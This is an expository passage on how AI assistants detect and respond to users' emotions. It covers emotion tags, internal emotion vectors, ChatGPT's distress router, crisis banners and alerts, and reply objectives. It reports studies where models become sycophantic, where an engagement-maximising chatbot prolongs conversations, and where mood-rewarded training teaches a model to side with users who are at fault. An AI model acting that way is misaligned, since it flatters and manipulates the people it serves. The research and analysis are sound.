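The standard doesn't include a compulsory list of emotions. Baggia and colleagues thought any fixed list would fail, because scientists disagree about which emotions to include and different products need different ones. Developers instead choose an existing vocabulary or write their own. As a result, two programs can both follow the standard and still be unable to exchange labels if one uses "frustrated" and the other has no such category.

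An emotion label for a language model can be as simple as a word in brackets. In *Reading the Mood Behind Words*, Jeong, Na and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality character that used such labels. One program transcribed the user's speech while another estimated the emotion from tone of voice. The system then put the label in front of the transcript, as in "[Sad] I ate lunch today", and sent both to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the model never to ignore the label, even if the words seemed neutral. It might say that lunch sounded great if the label was happy, but ask whether something had gone wrong if it was sad.

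Thirty undergraduates tried the character in Korean, with and without the tags. In each version they spoke 12 scripted lines in a happy, sad or angry voice. Most of the lines were bland, such as a forecast of heavy rain. On seven-point scales, they rated the version with tags higher for dialogue quality (5.44 against 4.63), emotional responsiveness (5.89 against 4.64) and rapport (4.80 against 3.81). Twenty-eight said they would prefer to use it in future. The version without tags scored slightly higher on attractiveness and interest.

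These results show that people like a character that responds to their tone, at least for a few minutes, but not that a separate voice detector is the best way to do this. The instructions for the version without tags told the model to show empathy only if the words themselves conveyed emotion, which probably made it seem colder than an ordinary assistant. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a version that detected emotion from the text. Their system also took about three seconds to reply, which would be noticeable in a real conversation.

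### When the tag is wrong

At first sight, the study suggests people will tolerate many wrong tags. The system tagged 72.0% of the lines correctly, including 95.4% of the sad ones but only 19.3% of the angry ones. The researchers think it did poorly on angry lines because their detector was trained on English speech, and anger sounds different in Korean.

However, the system was given the emotion each student was supposed to act. It used the correct tag if the probability of that emotion was above 0.25, and "neutral" if it wasn't. The character therefore failed to respond to most of the anger, but it could never respond to a sad student as if they were happy. An ordinary assistant isn't given the emotion in advance, so it could make that mistake.

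The rule against ignoring tags would make a detector's mistake worse. If the detector put "[Happy]" before the resignation message, the rule would require the model to respond to the positive tone, and it might congratulate someone who had just lost a promotion. Developers could reduce the risk by including a confidence score and telling the model that the tag may be wrong.

Even a small error in naming a feeling can change the tone of the reply. *A Multi-Agent Framework with Structured Reasoning and Reflective Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which several models divide up the work. In one example, a model labelled a speaker "angry" and the draft reply included the blunt phrase "You're just". Another model flagged the label as too strong. After the label was changed to "frustrated", the reply used "Maybe" instead and sounded gentler. The example doesn't show how often such errors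 happen or whether the second model usually catches them.

### Emotion vectors inside a language model

Researchers have begun to find out how a language model can respond to feelings without any emotion tag. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept.

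The researchers began with 171 emotion words. For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all, in which a character felt that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. Then they subtracted the average across all the emotions:

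anger vector = average activity in anger stories − average activity across all emotions

Finally, the researchers removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text. A vector counts as active when the model's current activity points in a similar direction. Vectors for similar emotions were close together, such as fear and anxiety or joy and excitement. The two main ways the vectors differed correlated with people's ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66), so the model's internal activity fits both the word format and the scale format.

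The vectors might have responded only to emotional words, so the researchers wrote 12 prompts that did not name the emotion. In one, which is much like the resignation message, a coworker had taken credit for the user's work and won a promotion. The "angry" vector was active, though the user also said they wanted to scream. The other vectors also generally matched their prompts.

A stricter test varied the dose in a prompt where a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for a sore back. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that as the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The wording was otherwise almost the same, so the vectors must have reflected what the dose meant.

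A variation on this prompt shows why developers should be careful about using the vectors to detect users' feelings. The user said they felt great and asked for more Tylenol, but the "terrified" vector was more active when they had taken 8,000 milligrams than when they had taken 1,000. The vector reflected the danger of the situation, so a system that treated it as the user's emotion would have labeled a cheerful user as terrified.

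The vectors can also reflect the emotion of the coming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for which a good reply would have a different emotional tone from the user's message, such as one from a user who was nervous about AI. Activity at the end of the message was almost unrelated to activity just before the reply began (a correlation of 0.11), and the later activity better predicted the reply's emotional content (0.87 against 0.59). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases, including one in which the user complained that the last answer had wasted their time.

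Each of these vectors reflects the emotion relevant to the current passage and doesn't by itself keep a running record of anyone's mood. Anthropic explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's at the end. The model can still use earlier emotional information, because it can draw on its activity at every previous token. In one test, a user described their marriage as going either well or badly, then mentioned an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Just before the reply, the "happy" vector was much more active if the marriage was going well. An auditor who wanted to know how the user had felt over a whole conversation would have to piece it together from many readings of the vectors.

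Researchers can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a vector while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors influenced how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed users whether or not they deserved it. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, positive vectors such as "loving", "happy" and "calm" were linked to sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The "loving" vector is also active when Claude comforts someone, so weakening it might reduce flattery but also remove kindness that the user needs.

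Other models have similar mechanisms. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) traced the components that produce emotional language and adjusted them to get the intended emotion in 99.65% of test outputs. This shows that the emotion a model expresses can be controlled precisely, but not that the model can accurately identify what a user feels. Neither study shows that the models feel anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't imply it.

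### Telling users what they feel

An assistant can keep its label private or say it aloud, as in "You sound angry about this." Psychologists call putting feelings into words affect labelling, and some evidence suggests that it calms people. In a brain-scanning study, *Putting Feelings Into Words* (2007), Matthew Lieberman and colleagues showed people photographs of emotional faces. The amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats, was less active when participants chose an emotion word for the face than when they chose a name for the person. However, labelling a stranger's expression is very different from discussing one's own feelings about something like a lost promotion.

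Later findings are mixed. In *Affect labeling*, an experiment with about 80 people, naming the feeling reduced distress when the experience was intensely negative but increased it when the experience was only mildly so. An assistant that comments on every trace of irritation could therefore make some users feel worse. *Gradual positive and negative affect induction* describes a theory that could help explain this, in which words partly create emotions by turning vague discomfort into something definite, such as loneliness.

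In most of this research, people choose the words for themselves. An assistant that supplies them could also change what people believe they feel. Stuart Valins showed something similar in 1966 by playing men a fake recording of their own heartbeat while they looked at photographs of women. The men gave higher ratings to the women whose pictures had coincided with a change in the heartbeat. For *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Aaron Springer, Victoria Hollis and Steve Whittaker asked people to try a program that supposedly measured the emotion in their writing. Many users trusted it even though its output was random.

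Neither experiment tested a chatbot that tells users how they feel, so the size of the effect in assistants is uncertain. A question is probably safer than a statement. Asking "Are you angry about it, or more disappointed?" lets the employee correct the assistant, and the answer is better evidence of the feeling than the assistant's original guess.

Even an accurate label may be less comforting when it comes from a machine. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply from either a person or a chatbot. The chatbot was better at identifying people's emotions, and its replies made them feel more heard. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

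A likely reason is that people want someone to care about them as well as understand them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, supports this with nine studies of more than 6,000 participants. People rated replies as more empathic if they thought a human had written them, even though AI had written them all. The difference was larger for replies that expressed shared feeling or care than for replies that only showed understanding. The employee may therefore accept "It makes sense that you're angry" from an assistant, but is likely to find "I'm hurting with you" less convincing.

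## Routing a conversation when distress is detected

An assistant that detects distress can reply more gently using the same model, or pass the message to a stricter model. It can also show a crisis script, usually a fixed panel with a helpline number, or send the conversation to a human reviewer, who may alert a parent, a friend or the emergency services. If the detector was wrong, a gentler reply does the user almost no harm, but an unnecessary visit from the police could do a great deal.

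### The ChatGPT safety router

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of switching models. In August 2025, OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT, a program that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are more resistant to attempts to get around them.

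Later that month, users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router chose a model for each message, so the stricter model might write one reply and the usual model the next. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley described the trigger more broadly, as "sensitive and emotional topics". Losing a promotion is an emotional topic, so even the employee's request for a resignation letter might have qualified.

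There is little evidence about what triggered the router in practice. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges in which a user called the chatbot "Nexus". The request "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, but the router sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to one labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Lex concluded that the router was policing affection. The sample is too small and unusual to show how often this happened to other people, and either the praise or the name could have made the difference. But it shows that the router acted on some messages with no sign of acute distress, which is consistent with Turley's broader wording.

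Many users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who wanted to stay with GPT-4o or whichever model they had selected. The Decoder reported that critics found the system patronising and wanted to know when and why it switched. Naming the model on request helps only those who already suspect a change. OpenAI could have shown the model's name beside each reply, which would have let users spot mistakes and complain about them, with very little downside. There is a fair argument against also giving the reason every time, because a notice saying "You seem distressed, so we have changed the model" might upset some people and annoy others.

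According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, on October 3 and found that it now handled distress as well as the reasoning model. If a user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model, the router would now send messages showing distress to GPT-5 Instant, which answered sooner, instead of the reasoning model.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription, to reasoning models. This also ended distress routing for them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. It may also have had commercial reasons. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, which was expensive,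 and an unnamed source said the slow answers were reducing daily use. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many complaints, left ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

It is unclear how much of the safety router remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a guide from late October 2026, explains how users choose a model and how long it should think, but doesn't mention routing for distress. The company's other 2026 announcements focus on training the models themselves to handle distress, on helplines and on alerts to other people. If the default model handles distress well enough, keeping the conversation with it is better than routing, because the tone doesn't suddenly change just after someone has confided.

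### How often users show signs of crisis

The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that, of users active in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

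The estimates were 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.05% figure also counts implicit signs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.15% of users.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still used these small percentages to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. The true number could be much higher or lower, because OpenAI can count only what its systems detect. The count will miss people who hide their intentions and may include some who are writing fiction. The company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

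Experts also disagree about what a good answer looks like. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses for OpenAI, and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Choosing at random, they would have agreed about half the time. This disagreement makes OpenAI's automated scores harder to interpret. The updated GPT-5 scored 91% on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, but the score measures compliance with OpenAI's own rules, and some clinicians would probably have written different ones. The experts did find 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

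### Why most alarms are false

Because suicidal messages are rare, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 500 out of a million messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.05%. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 450 correct alarms and 9,995 false ones.

- Correct flags: 500 × 0.90 = 450
- False alarms: 999,500 × 0.01 = 9,995
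- Share of flags that are correct: 450 ÷ (450 + 9,995) ≈ 4%

The detector raises about 22 false alarms for every correct flag and still misses 50 real cases. To make half its flags correct, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.045% without catching fewer real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

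False alarms also accumulate for each user. If every harmless message had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, someone who sent 100 in a week would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on certain people, such as crime novelists, nurses with work questions, and users who are very sad but not in danger.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag or by having reviewers check each flag. The table compares these options for the same million messages. The stricter detector catches 60% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of the other messages. The reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. These rates are invented, but in practice reducing false alarms in either way also means missing more real cases.

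| Design | Real cases found | Real cases missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Stricter detector | 300 | 200 | 200 | 60% |
| Original detector, then human review | 405 | 95 | 500 | 45% |

The right design depends on what the flag will trigger. The original detector is good enough for showing a helpline panel, since people who don't need the phone number can ignore it, but it would be a terrible basis for calling the police. Human review helps a good deal, but a service with a billion messages a day would have more than ten million flags to review. A company that wants people to check each flag therefore needs a much stricter automatic filter first, and that filter will miss more of the people in danger.

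### Helplines and crisis panels

Anthropic says in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer support that someone doesn't need than miss a person who could use it. A small classifier, separate from Claude, scans conversations in the Claude app. When it flags one, a banner offers helplines for the user's country from a directory kept by the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine. The banner may also offer a safety plan, which takes about five minutes to write on the website of Koko, a nonprofit. If the user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours. Neither ThroughLine nor Koko receives the conversation.

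Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, the classifier covers users at risk, people who are worried about someone else, and fiction with strong suicidal themes. A novelist may therefore find the banner irrelevant even when the system is working as intended.

Google's Gemini assistant has two levels of response to distress. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a "Help is available" panel for conversations in which a user may need mental health information. If there are signs of a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini instead offers a "one-touch" connection to a hotline. Tolomia (2026), in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*, reports that users can call, text, chat or visit the hotline's website, and that the card stays on screen after they engage with it. This is sensible because users could easily lose a panel that disappeared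 after one message, just when they had decided to use it.

Character.AI, the companion app, started with a simpler trigger. In October 2024 it said that certain phrases about suicide or self-harm would bring up a pop-up with the number of the US suicide prevention line. A list of phrases is easy to run and predictable, but it will miss anyone who expresses the same intention in other words. Over the next year the company announced better detection and a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

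A helpline panel does not help users who ignore it, so the assistant still has to continue the conversation well. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when users signalled self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but often misjudged whether to give information, listen or refer the user to someone else. The group recommended that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support. Anthropic restricts the Claude app to adults, but these misjudgments could affect them too.

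### Alerting another person

In September 2025, OpenAI began offering alerts to parents who link their accounts with their teenager's. If automated systems and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious danger, OpenAI may notify the parent. The alert contains only what the parent needs to support the teenager, and parents can't otherwise read the conversations. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company may also share information with emergency responders.

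Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
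3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, and aims to do so within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It includes no quotations from the chat.

This design handles false alarms well. The user agreed to it in advance and is told about a possible alert before anyone else, and a mistaken message leads to an awkward call from a friend. It is less suited to emergencies, when an hour can be too long to wait. ChatGPT still directs people to helplines and emergency services.

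Trusted Contact's greater weakness is that it protects only people who have set it up. NPR's reporter, who used ChatGPT, had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had a colleague who created a new account. When they asked the voice version about it, ChatGPT first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations and that adoption was "good", but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. They may therefore be reluctant to name anyone, although Lockman still saw the feature as another chance for human support.

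Meta's parental alerts, adopted in July 2026, go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools and whose teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with the Meta AI assistant (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). Good Morning America reported that a person reviews every flagged conversation before an alert goes out, but Meta also said it would "err on the side of caution" when a teenager's intent was unclear, which probably means more unnecessary alerts. These can do harm if a parent is causing the distress, or if the teenager learns never to mention such feelings again. But a missed case could end in a death, so it is reasonable for Meta to accept more false alarms for parental alerts than it would for police visits.

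Meta was also building a way to alert first responders when someone using its assistant seemed to be at imminent risk. Social Media Today quoted the company as saying it had made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. Those referrals presumably came from Meta's social networks, since the system for Meta AI wasn't finished. The figure doesn't show how many of the people were in danger or what happened when help arrived, which are the facts most needed to judge the policy.

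### Missed cases and long conversations

People in danger don't always say so. Suppose the employee who lost the promotion tells ChatGPT one evening that nothing matters any more, then asks the next day how to change who inherits their savings. After the earlier conversation, that question could be a warning sign, but a classifier that checks one message at a time probably wouldn't flag it because it is ordinary by itself. Systems can also miss distress in voice conversations, since audio models often fail to recognise fear.

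Anthropic's tests suggest that conversations are harder for models than single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, responded appropriately to more than 98% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 did so in only 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. The older Opus 4.1 fell much further, from 97% to 56%. The longer tests also check whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, which is harder than responding well to one clear request. Still, a near-perfect score on single messages is poor evidence that a model will handle a real crisis well.

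Anthropic also tested whether models could recover after a conversation had gone wrong. It gave newer models real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. The gap between models suggests that better training can prevent much of the decline.

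OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. In October 2025 it said that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published the following May, reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the rates, but an increase of that size means the model responded safely in at most two-thirds of cases before the update. The second test must therefore have been much harder than the first, so the "95% reliable" claim depends heavily on which conversations the company chose.

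The same update included a way to link separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use if a serious concern comes up later. With such a note, ChatGPT could answer the question about the inheritance more carefully. OpenAI says that in tests spanning several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

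However, the summaries create a record of some of the most sensitive things a person can tell a chatbot. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. An error in a summary can also last longer than a mistaken flag on one message, because it may affect how ChatGPT treats the person in later conversations.

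## Turning feelings into goals

An assistant that has some idea of what a user feels still needs an aim for its reply. The employee who lost a promotion to Sam has asked for a resignation letter tonight and is probably angry. Developers could build the assistant to treat that anger as a clue to what the employee wants, as something to reduce, or as an opportunity for a longer conversation. These aims can lead to different replies even if the assistant has detected and named the feeling correctly.

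### Three targets for one reply

If the feeling is a clue, the system lists things the user might want, estimates how likely each one is, and picks the reply with the highest expected value:

value of a reply = sum over all possible wants g of P(g | message, feeling) × V(reply, g)

P(g | message, feeling) is the probability that the user wants g, given what they wrote and seem to feel. V(reply, g) is how good the reply would be for someone who wants g. The feeling affects only the probabilities, so calming the user down doesn't make a reply better unless they want to be calmer.

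People make similar inferences about each other. In experiments from Wu, Baker and colleagues' *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, participants could use someone's emotional reaction to an outcome to tell what that person had wanted, whether or not the person had expected or caused the outcome.

With a mood target, each reply's score depends on how the user is likely to feel afterwards, regardless of what they want. With an engagement target, the score depends on how long the user is likely to keep talking or how often they are likely to come back.

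The table compares three replies to the employee, using invented numbers. In this example, there is a 0.4 chance that the employee truly wants to resign and a 0.6 chance that they would regret it.

| Reply | Value if truly wanted | Value if regretted | Expected value | User's valence afterwards | Further messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the letter | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.20 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Draft it and suggest waiting a night | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 | −0.6 | 2 |
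| Soothing talk | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 8 |

The draft has the highest expected value (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68) because it is useful in both cases. Soothing talk scores highest on mood and on further messages, but it does more harm than good for an employee who has made up their mind. Different guesses about mood could change the mood ranking, since someone desperate to leave might feel best once they have the letter.

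Now suppose the employee mentions that they accepted another job last week. The probability that they truly want to resign rises to 0.95. Writing the letter now scores 0.90, against 0.79 for suggesting they wait, because that suggestion would probably be a nuisance. A system with a mood or engagement target would use this information only if it changed how the employee will feel or how long they will talk.

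Misreading the employee can do much more harm in one direction than the other. If the true probability is 0.4 but the system estimates 0.95, it writes the letter, and the expected value falls from 0.68 to −0.20. If the true probability is 0.95 but the system estimates 0.4, it suggests waiting, and the expected value falls by only 0.11. A system that often misreads feelings should therefore favour replies that work reasonably well under several readings.

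The system could also ask the employee what they want. If it knew for certain, it would write the letter in one case and suggest waiting in the other, for an average value of 0.76. That is only 0.08 more than the value of the draft without asking, so a question is worthwhile only if it causes very little annoyance or delay.

### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft's XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014, is the clearest early example of a chatbot with an engagement target. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that it had reached more than 660 million users. Its developers treated a conversation as a series of decisions and tried to maximise the expected number of "conversation-turns per session", which averaged 23.

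XiaoIce's empathy module used classifiers to record each message's topic, the user's intention and opinion, and one of five types of emotion. It added any information it had about the user's age, gender, interests and personality. A set of rules then produced a similar record for the reply, and XiaoIce searched for or generated a response to match. A very negative message could activate a comforting skill.

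In one of the paper's examples, a user calls the conversation boring and later says they are going to bed. XiaoIce brings up a singer's music and offers to send a song, and the conversation continues for several more turns. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success for the component that changes the topic when a user loses interest, but the user might have been better off going to sleep. The component added 0.5 turns to the average session in a month-long test.

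The developers had a reasonable defence of their measure. They averaged it over one to six months, because a chatbot that drags out conversations with empty questions will eventually lose its users. They also kept skills that finished tasks quickly, even though these made sessions shorter. Measuring long-term engagement rules out the crudest tricks, but it doesn't distinguish people who return because XiaoIce improves their lives from people who return because they have nobody else.

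When the team tested the empathy module on the social network Weibo, turns per session did not change significantly. Active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, though such a large increase probably had other causes too.

### Choosing a strategy before replying

Researchers who build emotional-support chatbots often add an explicit planning step between detecting the user's feeling and replying. The survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these systems are meant to improve how the user feels and therefore need a suitable strategy. They might use validation (acknowledging that a feeling makes sense) or reframing (offering another way to see the situation).

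*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) uses a prompt that has the model first describe the user's situation, the beliefs that connect it to a feeling, the feeling itself and a plan for supporting the user. The model then names a strategy and writes the reply. For the employee, it might note that they think the managers will never choose them, infer that they feel humiliated, and plan to acknowledge that feeling before asking what happened. A developer can read such a plan and see where it went wrong. However, the prompt already sets comfort and support as the goal, so the model chooses only how to comfort the employee, even if all they wanted was a letter.

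Some systems also keep the strategy private. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) assigns a model a strategy and tells it to follow it without naming or explaining it. This need not be sinister, since friends don't normally announce that they are validating each other, and validation would usually pass the test of still working if the user knew about it. But users can't easily object to a strategy they don't know about.

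The system that comes closest to treating feelings as evidence is UKA, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, describe. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes up to three guesses at what the user needs, such as praise or a balanced analysis.
2. After each message, it estimates how likely someone with each need would be to write that message, and converts the results into probabilities.
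3. It looks up advice for similar situations in a memory that it built during practice conversations.
4. It drafts up to four replies and predicts how the user would react to each one under each guess.
5. It chooses a reply that fits the stored advice and would help to tell the guesses apart.

At the last step, the assistant might choose to ask the employee how long they have been thinking of leaving. Someone with a long-standing plan would probably answer differently from someone who first thought of it this afternoon.

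Xu and colleagues tested UKA on users simulated by another language model. With the largest model they tried, the users' emotion scores averaged 82.9 out of 100 at the end of a conversation, compared with 63.4 for a plain prompt. Most of the improvement came from the stored advice. Removing it cut the score to 70.5, while removing the step that models the user's needs cut it only to 79.2. Human judges preferred UKA to the plain prompt 65% of the time on average, but only 45% in one of the four comparisons.

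Given two guesses about a user's needs, UKA favoured the one that people considered closer to the truth in 65% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. But the emotional support test still scored the system by the simulated user's mood. Developers can therefore end up selecting a system for how it makes people feel, even if it reasons carefully about what they want.

Some researchers instead give a chatbot character its own feelings and goals. *Feeling First, Speaking Second* (Buscaroli and Tamburini, 2026) does this for the character of a man under police interrogation. This can make fiction more believable, but it doesn't help an assistant work out what its user wants.

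### Training on a simulated user's mood

RLVER is a training method that explicitly makes mood the target. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*RLVER*, 2025) used it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played users with different personalities, problems and hidden intentions. After each reply, it reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100. If the employee ended the conversation at 70, the model being trained would earn 0.7, with or without a letter. Its instructions also told it to "improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". The researchers call these rewards "verifiable" because anyone can inspect the reasoning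 behind the score, but the score isn't based on any real person's feelings.

The best version wrote out its thoughts before each reply. It scored 79.2 on new simulated conversations, up from 13.3 before training and close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Its mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

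Training also made the model show deep empathy more than eight times as often, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from "shallow solutions to genuine empathy", which suits users who want to be understood better than those who want practical help, such as a letter. The little advice the model gave lowered users' moods before training and raised them afterwards, so it may have learned when advice is welcome.

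In *Can You Break RLVER?*, Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested RLVER models on simulated users who were manipulative or hostile, or who demanded unconditional validation. One trained model scored 0.963 for its effect on these users' feelings, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. The two models did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well they tracked those feelings. If the same holds for real users, training can make a model much better at improving moods without making it better at recognising them.

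### When a better mood doesn't help

A reply can please someone and still be bad for them. In RLVER, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model learns from such users by training versions of Qwen2.5-7B with simulated users of whom 0% to 50% were validation-seekers. The models weren't told which users these were. The researchers then gave the models 1,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

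Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters who were at fault and didn't name anything they had done wrong. This figure stayed almost the same after training with no validation-seekers among the users, but rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share.

The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't, but it had become more likely to side with both groups. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. When posters at fault asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, the rate at which it sided with them rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they made no such request.

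The formula for treating feelings as evidence helps explain this. The model could tell little from users' opening messages about which of them wanted validation, so it learned replies that pleased the average user. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that were told each user's goal. These sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to side with other users who were at fault. Knowing what users want therefore doesn't solve the problem if V measures only how pleased they are.

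These results come mostly from one small model and from simulated users. Training on real people's approval or engagement raises similar problems, but people may react differently from a language model simulating them.

A model can be trained to be warmer without becoming less reliable. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 15,870 conversations, with either the original replies or warmer ones. Training on the original replies often reduced accuracy at least as much as training on the warmer ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warmer ones. The researchers attribute the losses in accuracy to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

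Their other experiment gives some reason for caution about warmth, though. It used training examples that better matched the tests, and compared warmth in every reply with a tone suited to the task. Constant warmth lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 percentage points. The task-suited tone lowered two of the scores by 6 and 8 points and raised the third by 20. The experiment didn't include a neutral tone, so it can't show how much of the loss warmth caused. But it suggests that comforting users only when they need comfort is safer than always trying to sound warm.

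Developers could also measure more than mood. *EIBench* (2026) scores how upset a simulated user is separately from how willing they are to trust or engage with the model, because a reply can relieve a feeling without improving the relationship. Separate scores would show when a reply calmed the employee but left them feeling patronised. But a charming assistant could score well on both without solving the user's problem.

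### When a bad feeling is fitting

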